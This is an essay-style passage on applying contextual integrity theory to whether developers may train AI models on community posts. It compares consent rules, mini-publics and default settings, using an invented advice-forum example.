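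Gains in one capability couldn't make up for falling below the minimum in another. Suppose an employer's software inferred from emails that a worker had stopped taking medication, and the company used this to offer help. The worker's health might improve, but if colleagues learned of the illness and shunned the worker, the loss of affiliation could still make the flow of information unjust. Roemmich and colleagues argue that such a minimum fits the theory's origins, because Michael Walzer, whose work inspired Nissenbaum, later accepted that some moral standards apply everywhere.

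Someone would still have to set the minimum. The rule would also not settle most decisions about training, since adding one forum post to a large dataset will rarely push anyone below that minimum. It is better suited to ruling out the worst uses of a model than to choosing its training data.

Diamantis also suggests that the theory could prioritize one party's view of the context, such as the data subject's. Google search would then be whatever its users take it to be, and Google's account of its business would matter less. Nissenbaum has similar sympathies, and warned in 2011 against seeing the internet as mainly commercial. Gianclaudio Malgieri proposed a related adjustment at the Brussels symposium that Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider describe. He would count people as vulnerable more readily when the imbalance of power was greater.

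This would narrow the disagreement but not end it. Diamantis notes that people use Facebook to meet friends, sell things and organise politically, so they don't all see it the same way. Contributors and data subjects can also disagree. The woman in the forum might come to see it as a place for educating the public, but her sister told her about the diagnosis in a private family conversation. And if a chatbot's friendly design shaped a user's view of it, that view may be the one the company wanted.

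Diamantis doubts that the theory would still be contextual integrity after these repairs. If one party's perception defines the context, the context is no longer social in the same sense. If the theory ranks dignity above every other value, its conclusions depend mostly on dignity. If it bans some practices everywhere, it partly gives up judging each context by its own norms.

The doubt about giving contributors' view priority matters less for a developer than for a judge. A judge has to be fair to both sides and can't simply adopt the user's description of a website. A developer who wants to know what contributors would regard as fair is asking about their view, so it naturally takes priority. The developer still has to consider people like the sister, who contributed nothing but appear in the data.

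Diamantis doesn't claim that any other theory would do better. Notice and choice and the division between public and private information already dominate American law, and Diamantis thinks privacy is shrinking under them. Privacy might erode more slowly under contextual integrity. The argument is also a prediction about courts that adopt the theory as a legal rule, and Diamantis cites no record of such courts to test it. Diamantis does think consent has the advantage of a fixed standard, since a company either obtained it or didn't. But under notice and choice, a company can often meet that standard by adding a paragraph to its terms, so its practices can become steadily more intrusive even if the standard never changes.

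## How could a developer turn these norms into a decision about data?

Even where norms are disputed, a developer still has to decide whether to include a collection of posts. Nissenbaum's 2010 book contains a nine-step method for judging a new practice, and *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) turns each step into questions a researcher can answer. A developer using the method would describe the flow of information and the existing norm in the first five steps, then judge the change and make a recommendation in the last four. Kumar and colleagues found that researchers who study how people use computers mostly stop after the description.

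Nissenbaum designed the method for studying one practice at a time. It doesn't cover which community supplied each part of a dataset, or what should happen when someone puts a model to a new use years later. Adding these questions from more recent proposals gives a developer seven steps.

| Step | Question for the developer | Has anyone tried it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Describe each flow | Who sends what to whom, about whom, on what terms and for what use? | Yes, including for commercial chatbots |
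| 2. Identify the community | Whose forum, clinic or archive did the data come from? | For small datasets, such as the 90 fan fiction stories |
| 3. Find its norm | What do members accept, and on what conditions? | Yes, with surveys and interviews, though rarely about training |
| 4. Check for a breach | Does the new flow depart from the norm? | Yes, often |
| 5. Evaluate the flow | Is it justified by its effects on people and on the context? | Seldom, and mostly in worked examples |
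| 6. Set conditions | What limits would make it acceptable? | In the fan fiction dataset, which users must agree not to train on; otherwise mostly on paper |
| 7. Review | Has the use, the recipient or the technology changed? | Apparently only proposed |

No published study seems to have taken a training dataset through all seven.

### Describing the flow and finding the norm

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies the first step to the policies under which large American AI companies report users' conversations to the police. In the original flow, a user sends thoughts, feelings and questions to a model so that it can generate a response. In the second, the company sends some or all of the conversation, along with account information, to law enforcement when its own criteria are met, within the limits of the law.

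Describing the original flow involves choosing how to state its purpose. The study used "to generate responses" as the baseline. If a company instead wrote "to provide and improve our services", training would look like part of the original flow. A developer should therefore base this description on what people came to the service to do, not on its own privacy policy.

Writing out the flows can also reveal overlooked risks. In Huang and Waeiss's Stanford study, most research proposals didn't explicitly discuss privacy, though most of the flows crossed contexts, often because someone would reuse the data or deploy the results elsewhere. PrivaCI reports that when the proposals described privacy risks, they often covered only the risk that someone could be identified. Having to name the recipient of every flow would have made the later flows harder for applicants to miss. But the study doesn't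 test whether this would lead applicants to design safer projects, and a flow that crosses contexts isn't necessarily a breach.

Kumar and colleagues offer a simple technique for the third step. They searched transcripts of 54 interviews about fitness trackers for passages that amounted to "this information flow is fine if…". They then grouped the conditions into 11 transmission principles for sharing fitness data with doctors and insurers, including need, consent and getting something in return. One person was comfortable with a doctor knowing the information but less comfortable with "it being in a file", a distinction that would not have shown up in a yes-or-no answer. A developer could ask contributors to complete the sentence "You may train on my posts if…" and use the answers to draft conditions for step six.

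Kumar and colleagues also conclude from their worked example that sending tracker data automatically to the clinic could violate contextual integrity, even though it seems to fit the norm that patients tell doctors about their exercise. In conversation, a patient can explain a strange reading, but automatic transmission removes that chance. One interviewee's tracker, for example, had recorded dozens of flights of stairs during a hurricane because the air pressure was changing.

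They allow an analyst who finds no breach to skip the evaluation, but a practice that a company had already made normal would not count as a breach, so it would never be evaluated.

### Old data with a new purpose

*CA-CI* (Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, 2026) offers a framework for the later steps that combines its minimum standard for ten human capabilities with purpose as a sixth parameter. Stating the purpose reveals changes in data use that don't alter the other five parameters. For example, an employer might use what its AI assistant has learned from summarising meetings to infer which employees are productive.

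In a conference talk, Roemmich and colleagues applied the framework to Foodinho, a food delivery company. A customer's rating of a delivery fits the norms of the marketplace when the company uses it to evaluate its service. When the company uses the same rating to evaluate the rider, the flow is also part of the employment context, and Roemmich and colleagues call its appropriateness ambiguous.

They then ask whether the riders' dignity is secure. If a system makes it impossible for people to reach the minimum in some capability, the practice is unacceptable. If it makes this harder but someone could fix the problem, the risk is high and the company has to reduce it. Foodinho had given riders incomplete and inaccurate information about its profiling, which made it harder for them to choose and pursue decent work. The proposed conditions include notice, consent, and a way for riders to see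 and contest their ratings.

A developer can use this to find an acceptable version of a project, not just to approve or reject it. Some conditions are stronger than others. A rider's consent means little if they need the job, but a right to contest a rating could change the outcome. Roemmich and colleagues have applied the framework only in theory, and they call for research into whether its verdicts match those of affected people and regulators.

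### One site and four decision rules

A developer who knows what every contributor thinks still needs a rule for combining their views. In an invented example, 1,000 people write answers on a site about law, money and family problems. Of these, 700 accept a non-profit organisation training AI on their answers, and 350 accept a company doing so. Everyone who accepts the company also accepts the non-profit.

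Forty of the contributors have written about escaping violent partners and would be in the most danger if a model exposed them. Ten of the 40 accept use by the non-profit, and two accept use by the company. Under the veto rule, a use is refused if most of the 40 object.

| Rule | Training by the non-profit | Training by the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority (at least 501) | Allowed, with all 1,000 people's posts | Refused |
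| Two-thirds (at least 667) | Allowed, with all 1,000 people's posts | Refused |
| Individual opt-out | Allowed, with 700 people's posts if every objector opts out | Allowed, with 350 people's posts if every objector opts out |
| Veto for the most exposed | Refused | Refused |

The majority and two-thirds rules give the same results here. Both let the non-profit use the posts of 300 people who object, including 30 of the most exposed, and both stop the company from using the posts of 350 people who wouldn't mind.

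Individual opt-out gives everyone what they want only if every objector opts out. If one in five does, the non-profit loses 60 contributors and keeps 940, while the company loses 130 and keeps 870, including 520 who object. The company ends up with nearly as much data as the non-profit, even though the contributors strongly preferred the non-profit.

Opt-outs can also distort the data, because the people who leave may differ from those who stay. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026), which examines the reuse of educational data, found that communicating a high risk of re-identification without enough care can increase opt-outs, and that plausible changes in opt-outs can greatly alter later analyses. If everyone who had escaped a violent partner left the invented dataset, the chatbot might give worse advice to people in that position. The developer would have to accept that possibility or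 reduce the risk of re-identification, because the remaining contributors' acceptance would be worthless if the developer hid the risk from them.

The veto protects the people with the most to lose, but it lets fewer than 40 people block something that 700 accept. A narrower version would remove only the 40 contributors' posts. That would usually be enough, provided the developer also removed replies that quoted those posts. A veto over the whole dataset makes more sense if the danger would remain without their posts, for example if the model could help someone recognise people in hiding by their writing style.

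Contextual integrity explains why the developer had to ask about the two recipients separately, though it doesn't tell the developer which rule to use. It also explains why the answer about the non-profit needs a condition. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) distinguishes consent to training from control over who may later adapt, deploy, redistribute or withdraw the model. If the non-profit trained a model and then sold it to a company, it would betray the 350 people who had accepted only the non-profit.

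### Who should settle the norm?

The developer wants the data and the site's owner may want to sell it, so neither should decide alone what contributors accept. A survey is more independent, but many respondents will answer without knowing how training works or hearing from anyone who disagrees.

The scholars Daniel Susser and Matteo Bonotti propose using deliberative mini-publics to identify informational norms. A mini-public is a small group, chosen by lottery to resemble a larger population, that studies a question and makes recommendations. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and select 30 to 200 of those who volunteer. The members hear from experts and interested parties, then discuss the question with a neutral facilitator. Ireland has used such groups to consider same-sex marriage and abortion.

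A mini-public suits contextual integrity because norms are shared. Survey respondents can state a preference without defending it, but members of a mini-public have to give reasons to people who would bear the consequences. Someone who is happy to see every post used may change their mind after hearing from a person in hiding.

Some evidence suggests that discussion helps. *Group discussion improves discrimination between privacy contexts* describes two preregistered, in-person experiments on judgements about acceptable data practices. The researchers were concerned that people often approve of data sharing without distinguishing between recipients or purposes, and they found that group discussion helped people distinguish between contexts. The ChatGPT users surveyed in 2025 also failed to distinguish between recipients, although they leaned towards disapproval. Discussion might have helped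 them make those distinctions, but it wouldn't necessarily have made their judgements fairer.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts mini-publics into "collective consent assemblies". A regulator or a company would submit a request to use data for some purpose. The assembly could accept it, accept it with conditions, or reject it. Only recommendations with at least 75% support would go forward. If technology or regulation changed, a new assembly with different members would reconsider the question.

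That threshold would produce no recommendation on the invented site. The non-profit has 70% support and the company faces 65% opposition, so neither acceptance nor rejection reaches 75%, and the existing default would continue. Real assemblies may agree more often. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of mini-publics in which 90% of proposed policies had more than 70% support, although members can usually revise a proposal until most support it.

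As an illustration, Kyi and colleagues describe a fictional assembly that refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on pictures people had uploaded to several online platforms. They wrote the whole scenario, including the assembly's questions and verdict, and a specialist in mini-publics checked that the procedure was realistic. The refusal is therefore not evidence of how real contributors would vote.

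The scenario is more useful as a design for an assembly. It includes people who never used the platforms, because other people's photographs may show them. Women and racialised people also meet in a separate assembly, because AI systems have harmed these groups before. Real assemblies organised with Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed what the public wants from AI, a much broader question than whether to release a particular collection of pictures.

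Chance could also decide a close case. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the invented site's 1,000 contributors, about one panel in five would include fewer than 67 who accept the non-profit. If such a panel voted before any discussion, the two-thirds rule would give the opposite verdict from a vote of the whole site. This would almost never happen under a majority rule.

Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that giving mini-publics the power to make political decisions would reduce the democratic legitimacy of the whole system. On the invented site, the other 900 contributors didn't elect the panel and can't remove it. Unlike citizens of a state, they can leave, but their old posts may already be in the dataset.

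The objection is weaker if the assembly only recommends the default setting that best reflects shared concerns, and each person can accept or change it. Kyi and colleagues suggest this version too, partly because European law requires specific consent from individuals.

### What the procedure would cost

Much training data comes without a reliable record of its source. In the image scenario, some users have deleted their accounts and many pictures show people whom nobody tagged. A developer who can't trace a text to any community can't complete the second step. The developer could still use material whose intended audience is obvious, such as a parliamentary record, but has no good basis for claiming that the people who wrote a set of personal messages of unknown origin would accept training on them.

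A web-scale dataset also draws on very many communities. A full citizens' assembly involves about 100 people for 20 days, or 2,000 person-days, so holding one for each of 1,000 communities would take two million person-days. Even the smallest kind, with 15 people meeting for two days, would take 30,000 person-days in total.

Kyi and colleagues would reduce the number of assemblies by holding one for each purpose, such as training image generators, and letting it set different conditions for different kinds of organisation and data. This is much cheaper, but it could miss local norms. Fan writers' rule against payment, for example, might never come up in a national assembly on training. Because communities react differently to the same flow, *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* combines the theory with research on how communities govern shared knowledge. A reasonable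 compromise would be to use general assemblies for ordinary material and separate ones for communities with sensitive data or unusual rules.

Protecting minorities within a community creates a privacy risk of its own, because somebody has to ask about violence, or search posts for it, to find the 40 most exposed contributors. Kyi and colleagues suggest surveys about people's specific vulnerabilities and past experiences of data misuse. The answers would form a new sensitive dataset, which should stay with an independent organiser and never reach the developer. Contributors could instead mark their own posts as sensitive without explaining why, though some would never see the option.

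Finally, if a contributor withdraws after training, the developer can't easily remove the effect of that person's posts on the model. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without those posts, which is expensive. Developers could limit the problem by making the decision about data before training, storing each community's data separately, and setting a date for retiring the model. A retirement date is enforceable only if the developer hasn't released the weights.

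### Norms for the default, consent for exceptions

A developer could combine norms, consent and terms of service, because each does one job better than the others. The community's norm would set the default, individuals could depart from it by consent, and the terms would disclose both. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum similarly argues that better privacy notices aren't enough without a "backdrop of context-specific substantive norms". The closest recent precedent is the suggestion that assemblies recommend defaults that individuals can change.

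On the invented site, an assembly that accepted the two-thirds rule and gave special protection to the 40 might recommend these settings:

| Use | Default | What an individual can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training by the non-profit, which may not pass the model on | On, except for the 40 most exposed | The 40 can opt in; everyone else can opt out |
| Training by a company | Off | Anyone can opt in |
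| A tool for identifying anonymous contributors | Forbidden | Nothing, because one person's consent would endanger others |

If one person in five changes a setting they dislike, the non-profit can use posts from 908 people and the company from 70. But 216 of the 908 object and haven't opted out. The developer could reduce the number of such objectors by asking every active user for a decision and leaving out accounts that nobody has used for years. It would then have less data but better grounds for saying that people accept its use.

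The company would get far less data than under an opt-out rule, and could try to persuade more people by offering payment, stronger safeguards or a useful service in return. Like Nissenbaum's theory, this puts the burden of persuasion on the party that wants to depart from the norm.

The terms would tell people what the default is, who set it and when, how to change it, and what happens to existing models if they withdraw. Editing the terms would not change the default. If the non-profit later wanted to use its model to screen job applicants, it would have to start again from the first step, even with the same posts and weights.
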